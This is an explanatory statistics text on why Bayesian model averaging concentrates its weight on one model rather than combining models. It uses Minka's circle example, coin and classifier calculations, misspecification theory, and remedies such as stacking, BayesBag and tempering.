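Minka's *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* is a two-page reply to Domingos's 2000 paper. It is dated 13 December 2002, although later authors often cite it as 2000. Minka did not dispute the error rates and found them unsurprising, partly because Domingos's own bagging paper had shown that combining models works by enriching the model space rather than by approximating BMA.

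Minka's argument starts from what BMA calculates, which is the probability of the next observation if exactly one of the listed hypotheses generated all of the data so far. This calculation does not look for a good blend of the hypotheses. BMA spreads its weight over several of them only because limited data cannot yet show which one generated the data. More data make the hypotheses easier to tell apart, so the weight narrows onto the most probable one, just as an estimate of an average narrows as the sample grows. This is why BMA is called soft model selection.

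The note then gives an example with three overlapping circles on a plane. The true class of a point is "o" if the point lies inside at least two of the circles, and "x" otherwise. Each circle is also a hypothesis that classifies the points inside it as "o" and the points outside it as "x". An equal vote among the three hypotheses classifies every point correctly, because the true class is defined by the same majority rule. Each circle alone makes mistakes, but no two are ever wrong about the same point, since any two that agree form the majority.

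BMA moves its weight away from an equal vote and onto the top circle, which has a slightly lower error rate than the other two because the circles are placed slightly asymmetrically. Minka plotted BMA's accuracy on fixed test data for training sets of up to 100 points. Accuracy fell as the training set grew, because more data moved the weights further from equality.

Suppose the top circle, A, misclassifies 18% of points, and circles B and C each misclassify 20%. Suppose the analyst also sets $\varepsilon$ at 20% for all three, so that each additional error divides a circle's weight by 4 relative to the others. The table assumes that each circle's errors occur at exactly the rate given here.

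| Training points | Errors by A, B and C | Weights on A, B and C | Error of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0% |
| 50 | 9, 10, 10 | 67%, 17%, 17% | 18% |
| 100 | 18, 20, 20 | 89%, 6%, 6% | 18% |
| 200 | 36, 40, 40 | 99.2%, 0.4%, 0.4% | 18% |

As long as no circle has more than half the weight, any two outvote the third, and the weighted vote is perfect. Once A passes 50%, it alone determines the classification. In this example, that happens when A has made just one fewer error than each of the other two circles. In real samples, chance determines when such a lead appears and which circle gets it first, so average accuracy over many samples would decline more gradually than in the table.

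In their longer draft, Davidson and Fan draw a different lesson from the circles. They argue that with only a few points, BMA gives the circles roughly equal weights, which is the best strategy, while a combination method might use only some of the circles and do worse. This is true at the very start, but in the numerical version BMA loses its advantage as soon as one circle has made one fewer error than each of the other two, which can easily happen within the first ten or twenty points.

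In the long run, BMA fails because it uses only one circle, when a vote among all three would be perfect. Overfitting isn't the cause, since circle A is the most accurate of the three on new points as well as old ones, and BMA correctly identifies it.

### One model for all the data, or a blend for each observation

The difference between BMA and a blend comes down to the order of a sum and a product. Let $x_i$ be the known features of example $i$ (a point's position, say), $y_i$ its class and $w_k$ the prior weight of model $k$. With the models already trained and the examples independent, BMA gives the whole data set the probability

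$$p_{\mathrm{BMA}}(D) = \sum_k w_k \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, M_k)$$

This is Clyde and George's lottery, with a single draw of a model for the whole data set. Each model has to account for all the data by itself, and a single bad miss lowers its whole product. A blend with fixed weights gives the data a different probability:

$$p_{\mathrm{blend}}(D) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid x_i, M_k)$$

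In a blend, a new random draw picks the model for each observation. One model can cover the examples that another gets wrong, so the hypothesis being tested is the blend itself. Minka writes down a version of the BMA formula and notes that it assumes exactly one hypothesis generated all of the data. He proposes assuming instead that some linear combination of the hypotheses generated the data, and the formula for the blend follows from that assumption.

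Two observations are enough to show the gap. Suppose model A gives the first observation a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, while model B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal prior weights, BMA gives the pair a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. The equal blend gives each observation a probability of 0.5, so it gives the pair 0.25. BMA does worse because the first observation raises its weight on A from 50% to 90%, and A then predicts the second badly.

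In the numerical version of the circles, all three circles agree on 42 of the first 100 points, and exactly one differs from the other two on the remaining 58. Where all three agree, the equal blend gives the true class a probability of 0.8. Where one differs, it gives (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. The blend therefore gives all 100 classes together a probability of $0.8^{42} \times 0.6^{58}$, about 3,900 times what circle A gives them. A Bayesian who included the equal blend among the hypotheses would strongly prefer it, but the original list contains only the three circles.

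Minka's remedy is to include each possible blend as a separate hypothesis in BMA. The analyst puts a prior on the sets of weights that define the blends, then updates by Bayes' rule. Minka says this converges to the optimal equal vote on the circle problem. In the numerical version, the blend with the best expected log score gives A about 40% of the weight and B and C about 30% each. No circle has more than half the weight, so this blend classifies every point as the equal vote does.

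BMA over blends also concentrates as data accumulate, but concentration does harm only when the hypotheses leave out a better one. Here it helps, because the hypotheses include the best blend. In the earlier rain example, the true chance is 70% and the two models always forecast 60% and 90%. If the analyst starts with every blend equally plausible and 700 of 1,000 days are wet, the share of the 60% model in the blend is about 67%, give or take 5 percentage points. After 100,000 days at the same rate, the uncertainty is only about half a point, and the posterior has narrowed onto a blend that forecasts almost exactly 70% rather than onto the 60% model.

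### Overfitting or the wrong question

Domingos and Minka both accept that BMA did worse than bagging in the experiments, that its weights quickly favour one model and that bagging gains by changing the model space. Monteith and colleagues quote Domingos as saying that BMA is the optimal method "given the 'correct' model space and prior distribution", which is consistent with Minka's reading of BMA.

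Domingos and Minka disagree about where the fault lies. Domingos argues that BMA itself overfits because it gives too much weight to small differences in training accuracy. Minka argues that its only flaw is the belief that it is an algorithm for model combination. On his view, a heavy weight on the best model correctly answers the question of which single model generated the data, and researchers who want a good blend should ask about blends of models instead.

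Minka is more cautious about the experiments, writing that this kind of mismatch "may be to blame" in all of Domingos's results. The circle example proves that BMA can lose to an equal vote without any overfitting, but it does not show that this happened on the 26 databases. The example is also an extreme case, because its true rule is exactly an equal vote among the hypotheses, and few real databases can have such a rule.

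Domingos's own data partly support Minka's reply. The imitation experiment suggests that C4.5's usual choices were too simple for many of the databases, so the best available classifier was often missing from the models BMA was weighting. The positive correlations between errors on seen and unseen examples suggest that the steep weights usually favoured the better models. BMA's slight loss to a single model could also have a cause other than overfitting. If the rule sets in the 2000 study came from random samples, as the models in the bagging study did, each had learned from only about 63% of the examples. By putting nearly all the weight on one of them, BMA would then have relied on a model trained on less data than the single model.

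None of this rules out overfitting. The correlation was 0.5 or lower in more than half of the databases, so a lucky model could easily get most of the weight, and Domingos reported finding overfitting when he investigated the high error rates. Both problems can occur together. For example, BMA might put nearly all its weight on one tree when a vote would have been better than any single tree, and that tree might not be the best of the 25.

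More data would help tell the two explanations apart. A loss caused by overfitting should shrink as the training set grows, because training accuracy becomes a more reliable guide to accuracy on new cases. A loss caused by mismatch should persist, and in the circle example it grows. A comparison at only one training-set size per database cannot separate the two explanations. Minka also thought that public benchmarks were a poor test in general, because they measure how robust an algorithm is to the quirks of real data, not how well it exploits the assumptions behind its design. A test of BMA's design would use data generated by one of the listed models. Minka's note includes no new experiment on Domingos's databases, though Monteith and colleagues later used the same 26, along with 24 others, to compare BMA with Bayesian weights on blends.

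## Why the weight moves to one model when all are wrong

Minka's reply relies on the mathematical claim that, as data accumulate, BMA's weight concentrates on a single hypothesis, even if that hypothesis did not generate the data. The proof takes only a few lines for independent observations and a short list of fixed models.

For example, a forecaster might have only two models of a fair coin, both wrong. Model A gives heads a probability of 0.4 on every toss, and model B gives it 0.7. Each starts with a weight of 50%.

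### The log odds as a running total

After $n$ tosses, the log odds of A over B are

$$L_n = \log \frac{w_A}{w_B} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid A)}{p(y_i \mid B)}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the prior weights, so the first term is zero here. Each toss adds one log-likelihood ratio to the total. Tails adds log(0.6/0.3), or 0.693, and heads adds log(0.4/0.7), or −0.560. A fair coin produces both equally often, so the average toss adds about 0.067.

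Like any expected difference in log scores, this average is the gap between the two models' KL divergences. With $p$ for the true distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid A)}{p(y \mid B)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, B) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, A)$$

The divergence is 0.0204 nats for A and 0.0872 for B, which leaves a gap of 0.0668 nats per toss.

The expected log odds therefore grow in proportion to $n$. The random variation around them grows more slowly, because runs of heads and runs of tails partly cancel. Its standard deviation is 0.626 for one toss and $0.626\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent tosses. A hundred times as many tosses multiply the expected log odds by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10. The expected log odds eventually far exceed the variation, however small the gap, so A's weight, $1/(1+e^{-L_n})$, tends to 1.

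| Tosses | Expected log odds for A | Standard deviation | Chance that A is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 69 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 83% |
| 350 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 66.8 | 19.8 | 99.96% |

The expected log odds correspond to odds of 99 to 1 after about 69 tosses, but their standard deviation is still larger than their expected value, and B is ahead in about 17% of runs. The expected value reaches two standard deviations only after about 350 tosses, so the ranking takes roughly that long to become dependable.

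The proof uses only the fact that A's divergence is smaller than B's. If A were the true model, its divergence would be zero and the argument would be the same. With more than two models, the argument applies to the closest model and each of the others in turn.

A blend with two-thirds of the weight on A and one-third on B gives heads its true probability of 0.5. As in the rain example, BMA usually passes near the best blend, here after about ten tosses, and then keeps shifting weight toward A. Its expected loss per toss ends up at 0.020 nats, four times the 0.005 it had before seeing any data. Yao and colleagues point out that stacking converges to the best blend instead.

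### What a high weight shows

Suppose 500 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads. The odds for A over B are then about $10^{29}$ to 1. But under A, the expected count is 400 with a standard deviation of 15.5, so 500 is more than six standard deviations away, and any standard test of fit would reject A. A gets almost all the weight only because B fits even worse. If the forecaster adds a fair-coin model with the same prior weight as the others, A's weight falls from almost 1 to about one in 700 million.

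A high posterior weight therefore means that a model is less wrong than its rivals on the kind of data observed, but not necessarily that it fits well. The log odds depend only on the gap between the two models' divergences, so two excellent models can produce the same weights as two terrible ones.

"Less wrong" here means only having a better expected log score. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that the model with the smallest KL divergence is often of no interest in itself. But it is sometimes also the best model for another task. In standard linear regression, for example, it has the smallest expected squared error of any model on the list.

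Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, compares Bayes' rule to natural selection. Each hypothesis is like a type in a population, with its weight as its share of the population and its likelihood as its fitness. This selection can only spread the fittest type already present. Shalizi also proved a limit on how far the averaged forecast can end up from the truth. The limit depends on the divergence of the best available hypothesis, which cannot be determined from the weights.

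### Berk's theorem and models with parameters

The general result goes back to *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), which studied the posterior distribution of a parameter without assuming that any value of it was correct. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of values that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. For independent data, Shalizi explains, these are the values with the smallest KL divergence among those the prior allows. If the model is correct, the carrier is the single true value, but otherwise it can contain several. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions for the posterior to narrow to one point, again without assuming a correct model. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to models that no finite set of parameters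 can describe.

When competing models have their own parameters, the long-run result depends on how close each model's best-fitting parameter value is to the truth. Suppose model C gives heads a fixed but unknown probability between 0.55 and 0.9. Its closest value to the truth is 0.55, with a divergence of 0.005, so C will eventually overtake A. Averaging over worse values lowers C's log marginal likelihood, but the reduction in nats grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses.

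Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, give a standard formula for this cost. It requires some regularity conditions, including that the best value does not lie at the edge of the allowed range. With $\theta_k^*$ for the best-fitting value in model $k$ and $d_k$ for its number of parameters,

$$\log \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid \theta_1^*, M_1)}{p(y_i \mid \theta_2^*, M_2)} + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2} \log n$$

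The error in this approximation stays bounded as $n$ grows. The sum is the same running total as for the coin, and the last term is the penalty for extra parameters. At 1,000 observations, the penalty is about 3.5 nats per extra parameter, while the sum is about 67 nats if the best-fitting versions differ by as much as A and B do.

### What delays the concentration

Prior weights only set the starting point of the log odds. If the forecaster gives A a prior weight of 1% instead of 50%, the log odds start at −4.6, and it takes about 69 tosses on average to bring them back to zero. A prior weight of one in a million takes only about 207 tosses, and data can eventually overcome any prior weight except zero. Making the prior on a parameter inside a model ten times wider lowers that model's log odds by about 2.3, which takes about 34 tosses to offset.

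The size of the KL gap matters much more. In his note, Minka gives the example of two classifiers with error rates of 20% and 19.99%, and says BMA will eventually put all its weight on the second. If both likelihoods use an error rate of 20%, the expected log odds would take about 33,000 examples to reach 99 to 1.

*Additive Bayesian Variable Selection Under Censoring and Misspecification* (Rossell and Rubio, 2021) derives the gap for regression models with normally distributed errors. When every outcome is fully observed, the gap per observation is the log of the ratio of the models' typical prediction errors. If one model's errors are 10% larger, the expected log odds reach 99 to 1 after about 48 observations, ignoring any penalty for extra parameters. If they are 1% larger, it takes about 460. The paper adds that using the wrong family of models usually shrinks these gaps, which makes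 real effects harder to detect.

A small gap between two models delays a dependable ranking more than it delays high expected odds. If B gave heads a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.7, the expected log odds would reach the log odds of 99 to 1 after about 1,050 tosses, but the expected lead would not reach two standard deviations until about 38,000. Between those points, the worse of two nearly tied models often gets a high weight.

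Wide predictive distributions also slow the shift in weight. Suppose two models with equal prior weights forecast the daily temperature with normal distributions centred on 20 and 22 degrees, and the true average is 20.5. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the expected log odds grow by 0.25 nats per day and reach 99 to 1 in about 18 days. If both have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, they grow by 0.01 nats per day and take about 460 days. Widening both forecasts divides every term in the running total by 25, so the same model is ahead on any given day in both cases, but its weight is smaller with the wider forecasts.

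Dependence between observations can have the opposite effect. Suppose each toss has an 80% chance of copying the previous result and a 20% chance of being a fresh toss of the fair coin, but models A and B both treat the tosses as independent. Half of the results are still heads in the long run, so the expected log odds still reach 99 to 1 after about 69 tosses. However, the results come in long streaks, which roughly triple the standard deviation, so the ranking becomes dependable only after about 3,200 tosses instead of 350. If the copies were labeled and both models used only the fresh tosses, the expected log odds would take about 344 tosses to reach 99 to 1.

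Earlier proofs for wrong models assumed independent data, but Shalizi showed that the weight can also concentrate when the data have complicated dependencies and every hypothesis is wrong. The main requirement is that each hypothesis's average log score, relative to that of the true process, converges. The weight on a worse hypothesis then shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its long-run divergence per observation and the lowest among the hypotheses. The full result also needs conditions on how the prior fits the data-generating process, which a forecaster cannot check from the prior alone.

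### When the weight does not settle on the closest model

If two models are exactly tied, the expected log odds stay at zero. Suppose a coin is fair and the two models give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Each toss then moves the log odds up or down by 0.405 with equal probability. After 10,000 tosses, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 41, and there is roughly a 91% chance that one model has more than 99% of the weight, although neither is closer to the truth. Chance determines which model leads, and the leader keeps changing. Berk had already given an example in which the asymptotic carrier contains several values and the posterior never converges.

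Two models can also tie when one is nested in the other, meaning that it is a special case of it. For example, a model with a fixed 50% chance of heads is nested in a model that allows any constant chance. They tie if the best version of the larger model is no better than the simpler one. The penalty for extra parameters then slowly moves the weight to the simpler model. If exactly half the tosses are heads, and the larger model starts with every chance equally plausible, the odds for the simpler model are about 8 to 1 after 100 tosses, 80 to 1 after 10,000, and 99 to 1 after about 15,400. These odds would be the same if the tosses were not independent, and both models were therefore wrong, because the probability each model gives the data depends only on the number of heads and tails.

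Rossell and Rubio proved the same difference in speed for wrong models of survival times. A model that leaves out a useful predictor loses weight exponentially as the sample grows, while the weight of a model that includes everything useful plus one superfluous linear effect shrinks only by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ under an ordinary normal prior. Misspecification does not change this slower rate, but a prior that gives no density to an effect of exactly zero can raise the factor to about $n^{3/2}$.

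A list with infinitely many models may have no model closest to the truth. Shalizi's example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Each hypothesis predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of earlier symbols. None is correct, because when those earlier symbols are all 1s, they don't show whether the length of the run so far is odd or even. Using more earlier symbols brings a hypothesis closer to the truth, so the weight keeps moving to hypotheses that use more of them and never settles on one.

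When the list of models is long, the posterior weight can fail to settle on the closest one, or take a long time to do so. In regression experiments like the earlier flat-curve one, Grünwald and van Ommen found that most of the weight moved to increasingly complex models as the sample grew, although the closest model was the simplest and had substantial prior weight. In a related test with a single large model, the posterior did eventually concentrate on the best parameter values, but it needed far more data than it would have if the model had been correct. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) also uses examples to show that concentration requires more than the usual condition that the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the closest distribution. These problems do not affect the coin example, which has only two fixed models.

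Which model is closest can change if the process changes. Suppose the coin is fair for 350 tosses, which gives A an expected lead of 23.4 nats, and then changes to a 70% chance of heads. Model B is now exactly right, but each new toss reduces A's lead by 0.184 nats on average. It takes about 127 tosses for the lead to disappear, and for most of that time BMA's forecast stays close to 40%. If the coin had been fair for 3,500 tosses, it would have taken about 1,270.

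If the process keeps switching between the two coins, the closest model depends on how often each coin is used. The weight moves to A when fewer than about 27% of the tosses come from the 70% coin, and to B when more do. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) defines the closest models relative to the mix of conditions in which the data arose. The posterior weight then moves toward the models closest for the mix so far, and it may never settle if the mix doesn't. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, describes methods that let the weights vary over time and an election forecast that applies them to a series of polls.

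## Overconfident weights when models are nearly tied

A posterior weight of 99% is overconfident if a reader takes it as near-certainty that the model is true, because no model on the list is true. A forecaster can instead take the weight as confidence that the model is the closest to the truth, but when two wrong models are nearly tied, the weights are often far too extreme for that reading too.

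### A fair coin between two biased models

In the earlier example of an exact tie, the coin is fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. After 10,000 tosses, one model has more than 99% of the weight in about 91% of runs, purely by chance. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox. Only 11 results, from 4,995 to 5,005 heads, leave both models with more than 1% of the weight. That number stays at 11 with more tosses while the range of likely results widens, so both models keep more than 1% in 27% of runs with 1,000 tosses but in only 0.9% of runs with a million.

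Suppose the coin lands heads 5,006 times in 10,000 flips. Heads then outnumber tails by 12, and each extra head multiplies the odds for the 0.6 model by 1.5, so the odds are about 130 to 1 and the model's weight is 99.2%. Six heads more than expected is unremarkable for a fair coin, because the standard deviation is 50. But Bayes' rule compares only the two listed models, and both fit badly. The result is about 20 standard deviations too low for the 0.6 model and about 20 too high for the 0.4 model. Both models give it a minute probability, but the probability under the 0.6 model is about 130 times larger.

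If one of the two models had to be right, 99.2% would be the correct weight. But the result is very weak evidence about which model is closer to the truth, because the log odds are 4.9 and would vary across repeated experiments with a standard deviation of about 41.

Huggins and Miller proved that the same thing happens in general. If two models make different predictions but are equally wrong, and the observations are independent, then under mild conditions the weight on each model tends to either 0 or 1 as the sample grows, each with probability one half. Yang and Zhu had proved a more limited version.

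Overconfident weights do less harm when the tied models give nearly the same estimate. Yang and Zhu also consider an unbiased weighing scale and two models, one allowing any negative bias and the other any positive bias. With enough data, both models estimate a bias very close to zero, so it hardly matters which one gets the weight. If both assume the correct standard deviation for the measurement error, the weight on each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and one of them gets more than 99% in only 2% of data sets. If both assume a standard deviation one-third of the true one, one of them gets more than 99% in 44% of data sets.

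### When one model is slightly closer

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties behave similarly until the sample is very large. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They replace the 0.4 model with one that gives heads a probability of 0.42, which is slightly closer to the fair coin than 0.6 is. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of runs, and the better one does in about 59%. So when a model has more than 99% of the weight, it is the worse model about one time in five. The worse model gets such a weight in more than 1% of runs at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

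The problem depends on how different the two models are, as well as on the gap between their KL divergences. The gap is the same, about 0.0074 nats per toss, whether 0.42 is compared with 0.4 or with 0.6. But 0.4 and 0.42 make similar predictions, so the log odds between them vary much less from run to run. The better model's expected lead reaches two standard deviations after about 120 tosses, compared with about 9,600 for 0.6 and 0.42, which err in opposite directions. In both cases the expected log odds reach 99 to 1 after about 620 tosses, which is long after the ranking becomes dependable for the similar models but long before it does for the opposed ones.

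Minka's example of two classifiers with error rates of 20% and 19.99% shows how much data it can take before the better model reliably gets more weight. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 10% of cases, and the likelihood assumes that 20% of the recorded classes are wrong. Only the disagreements affect the odds, and each one multiplies them by 4 in favour of whichever classifier was right. In 1,000 examples there are about 100 disagreements. The better classifier should be right on average in 50.05 of them and the other in 49.95, but the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of 10. If they start with equal weights, a lead of four gives either classifier 99.6% of the weight.

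| Examples | Chance that one classifier has over 99% of the weight | Chance that it is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | 51% |
| 33,000 | 95% | 52% |
| 1 million | 99% | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.8% | 84% |
| 40 million | 99.98% | 98% |

The expected log odds reach the equivalent of 99 to 1 at about 33,000 examples, but at that point the classifier with more weight is only slightly more likely than not to be the better one. The better classifier's expected lead doesn't reach two standard deviations until 40 million examples. That number is proportional to how often the classifiers disagree, so it would be 4 million if they disagreed on 1% of cases.

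Using the worse classifier would cause only one extra error in 10,000 cases. The weights are more harmful when someone reports them as a finding about the two classifiers, or when they exclude a classifier that would have been useful in a combination because it makes different mistakes.

### Published results that change with the sample

With real data, nobody can rerun the experiment thousands of times, but the bootstrap approximates this by resampling the original data with replacement, as bagging does. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) used the bootstrap to check two published model comparisons.

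Oelrich and colleagues reexamined a comparison by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters of nine versions of a macroeconomic model. The model, which has since become the starting point for most models of its type, describes seven economic time series. Eight of the versions fixed certain parameters that the base version estimated. One of these eight had a posterior weight of 0.99 and the base version had 0.01, but Smets and Wouters carried on with the base version. Oelrich and colleagues resampled blocks of consecutive observations, to preserve most of the dependence over time, and recalculated the weights 1,000 times. In 35% of these replicates one model had a weight above 0.99, but it was not the same model each time, and five different models reached that weight in at least one replicate. A different restricted version from the one that originally had 0.99 received more than 90% of the weight in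 a large fraction of the replicates.

The other comparison used brain scans of people listening to intelligible speech to infer which of three brain regions the sound signal enters first. It gave a weight of 1.00 to a region towards the back of the temporal lobe. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, most of the resamples still favoured that region, but a non-negligible share gave conclusive support to a region further forward. Few resamples gave weak evidence, because the log odds varied so widely that they were usually far from zero, whether positive or negative. The original answer may well be right, but a different group of 25 people could have produced equal certainty about another region.

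To find out what causes such reversals, Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for two linear regressions with the same known noise level. Their Theorem 1 identifies three sources:

- **Different approximations.** The variance rises with the distance between the two models' best approximations to the truth. This is the effect that separates 0.42 against 0.6 from 0.42 against 0.4.
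- **Flexibility the models do not share.** Two regressions with many predictors, none in common, can each fit chance patterns that the other cannot. Predictors that appear in both models add nothing to the variance.
- **Too little assumed noise.** If the true noise variance is twice the assumed one, the contribution from different approximations doubles and the contribution from unshared flexibility quadruples.

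How wrong the models are does not directly affect the variance, but very wrong models have more room to differ from each other. The result complicates David Draper's advice to compare widely different models to capture the full uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues consider this a good strategy if the analyst can also include models that fall between them. If the analyst compares only a few very different models, the weights are very likely to be overconfident. Comparing regressions that share most of their predictors is safer.

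The nine macroeconomic models may not be an exception, even though each variant differs from the base version only in its fixed parameters. With seven outcomes, small differences between models can matter a great deal if they affect combinations of outcomes that vary much more than the models assume.

Computation can add to the instability. Analysts usually have to estimate marginal likelihoods by simulation (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024, *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*), and an error of 2.3 nats in one of these estimates changes the odds between two models tenfold.

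### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu's work grew out of a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Biologists reconstruct the family tree of a group of species from DNA, treating each possible tree as a model and calculating its posterior weight. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave a biologically reasonable tree a weight of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. Weights of 100% later became so common that researchers often print only the weights below 100%. Yet different sets of species, or different assumptions about how DNA changes, can give conflicting trees with equally high weights.

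These comparisons are between wrong models, because every tree comes with a simplified description of how DNA evolves. To reproduce the puzzle, Yang and Zhu simulated four species that split from a common ancestor at the same moment, so none of the three possible branching trees was better than the others. Some sites in the simulated DNA changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed the same rate at every site. A single tree received more than 99% of the weight in 8% of the data sets with the shortest sequences and in 97% of those with the longest.

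In another simulation, one tree was correct, but the branch that distinguished it from the alternatives was very short. The analysis again assumed a single rate of change.

| DNA sites | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 sites made the results worse. The extra data pushed the weights towards 0 and 1 faster than they helped identify the right tree.

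Yang and Zhu discuss one response, that the user is at fault for leaving the true model off the list. In the first simulation, adding a tree on which all the species split at once would solve the problem, just as adding a fair-coin model would for the coin. But biologists may find a simultaneous split implausible, and the weights then depend heavily on the prior weight given to that tree. And no one can put a fully correct description of DNA evolution on the list. Yang and Zhu accept that the behaviour may be legitimate in theory, but argue that a method used in practice should not be so sensitive to its assumptions.

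Real DNA can produce the same contradictions. Huggins and Miller analysed DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus under five models of how the sequences evolve. For each model, they found the smallest set of evolutionary trees that together held 99% of the posterior weight. The simplest model shared almost none of this weight with any of the others (0.2% in one case and zero in the rest), so at least some of these near-certain conclusions must have been wrong.

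### Averaging the weights over resampled data

Oelrich and colleagues used the bootstrap to diagnose overconfidence, and Huggins and Miller use it to remedy the problem with a method that the statistician Peter Bühlmann named BayesBag. The analyst draws about 100 bootstrap data sets, calculates the posterior weights on each by Bayes' rule, and averages the weights. Unlike in Domingos's bagging experiments, the list of models stays the same and only the weights change.

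For the coin with 5,006 heads in 10,000 tosses, the number of heads in a resample of the same size varies around 5,006 with a standard deviation of 50. About 55% of resamples therefore favour the 0.6 model, nearly all of them strongly, and the rest favour the 0.4 model just as strongly. The average weight on the 0.6 model is about 55%, instead of the 99.2% it gets from the original data.

Huggins and Miller's theorem also covers near ties. Let $r$ be the expected log odds for the better model divided by the standard deviation of the log odds. In the classifier example, $r$ is 1 at 10 million examples and 2 at 40 million. The table gives the large-sample results that follow from the theorem when each resample is as large as the original data set.

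| $r$ | Bayes' rule: better model's weight is near 0 | BayesBag: better model's weight is below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact tie) | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |

When two models are exactly tied, BayesBag with full-sized resamples gives each a weight that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, as with the unbiased scale. Smaller resamples bring the weight closer to 50%. The theorem guarantees that it converges to 50% if the resample size becomes a vanishing fraction of the sample size $N$ but still grows faster than $\sqrt{N}$.

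Huggins and Miller therefore suggest, as rough guidelines, resamples of $N^{0.95}$ observations by default and $N^{0.75}$ when the models are probably badly wrong and data are plentiful. For 10,000 observations, these sizes are about 6,300 and 1,000. With 1,000 tosses in each resample, the weight on either coin model would fall between 27% and 73% in about 95% of experiments.

On the whale data, BayesBag gave every pair of evolutionary descriptions some overlap, typically 30% to 50%. Results from two halves of the DNA also agreed better than they had under Bayes' rule. Because overlap can rise when a method spreads its weight thinly over many trees, Huggins and Miller checked the two trees that the most flexible DNA description had favoured under Bayes' rule. These two trees still had substantial weight in all but one of the BayesBag analyses.

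BayesBag's stability also makes it more cautious when a listed model is true. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and 60 of 100 tosses are heads. Bayes' rule gives the 0.6 model odds of about 3,300 to 1, or 99.97% of the weight. BayesBag with full-sized resamples gives it 96.7%, or about 30 to 1. The forecast barely changes, but a researcher who needed strong evidence for the true model would have to collect more data. In Huggins and Miller's regression simulations, resamples of size $N^{0.95}$ or larger gave results close to the ordinary posterior when a listed model was correct, while much smaller ones moved the results noticeably towards the prior.

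BayesBag also takes about 100 times as much computation, though the calculations can run in parallel. Its theory assumes independent observations. If a coin's results come in streaks, ordinary resampling breaks up the streaks and understates how much the log odds would vary in a new sample. Resampling whole blocks, as Oelrich and colleagues did, is a natural extension, but Huggins and Miller left its theory to future work.

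Later work has developed bagging mostly for parameters inside one model. *Variational bagging* (2025) combines bagging with a faster approximation to the posterior and gives a way to choose the resample size. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) applies it to a method that derives uncertainty about parameters by simulating future observations, but neither paper sets weights on rival models.

A newer approach estimates the gap between models directly instead of computing posterior weights. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (Choi, Spencer and Miller, 2026) treats each model's log loss on every observation as the data. The difference between two models' average losses estimates the difference in their KL divergences from the true distribution, and the spread of the losses shows how uncertain that estimate is. For the coin with 5,006 heads, the 0.6 model's estimated advantage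 is 0.0005 nats per toss, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.0075 to 0.0085. The models are therefore practically tied, which an analyst couldn't tell from the weight of 99.2% or even from BayesBag's 55%. The analyst can then choose the simplest model whose divergence is within a stated tolerance of the smallest.

### Tempering the likelihood

Another remedy reduces the influence of the data. In tempering, the analyst raises the likelihood to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. For models without free parameters, the weights become

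$$p_\lambda(M_k \mid D) \propto p(D \mid M_k)^{\lambda}\, p(M_k)$$

A learning rate $\lambda$ of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and 0 leaves the prior weights unchanged. Values in between multiply the data's contribution to the log odds by $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the 5,006 heads produce log odds of 0.49 instead of 4.9, and the weight on the 0.6 model is 62%. For models with parameters, the likelihood is raised to the power $\lambda$ at each parameter value and then averaged over the prior.

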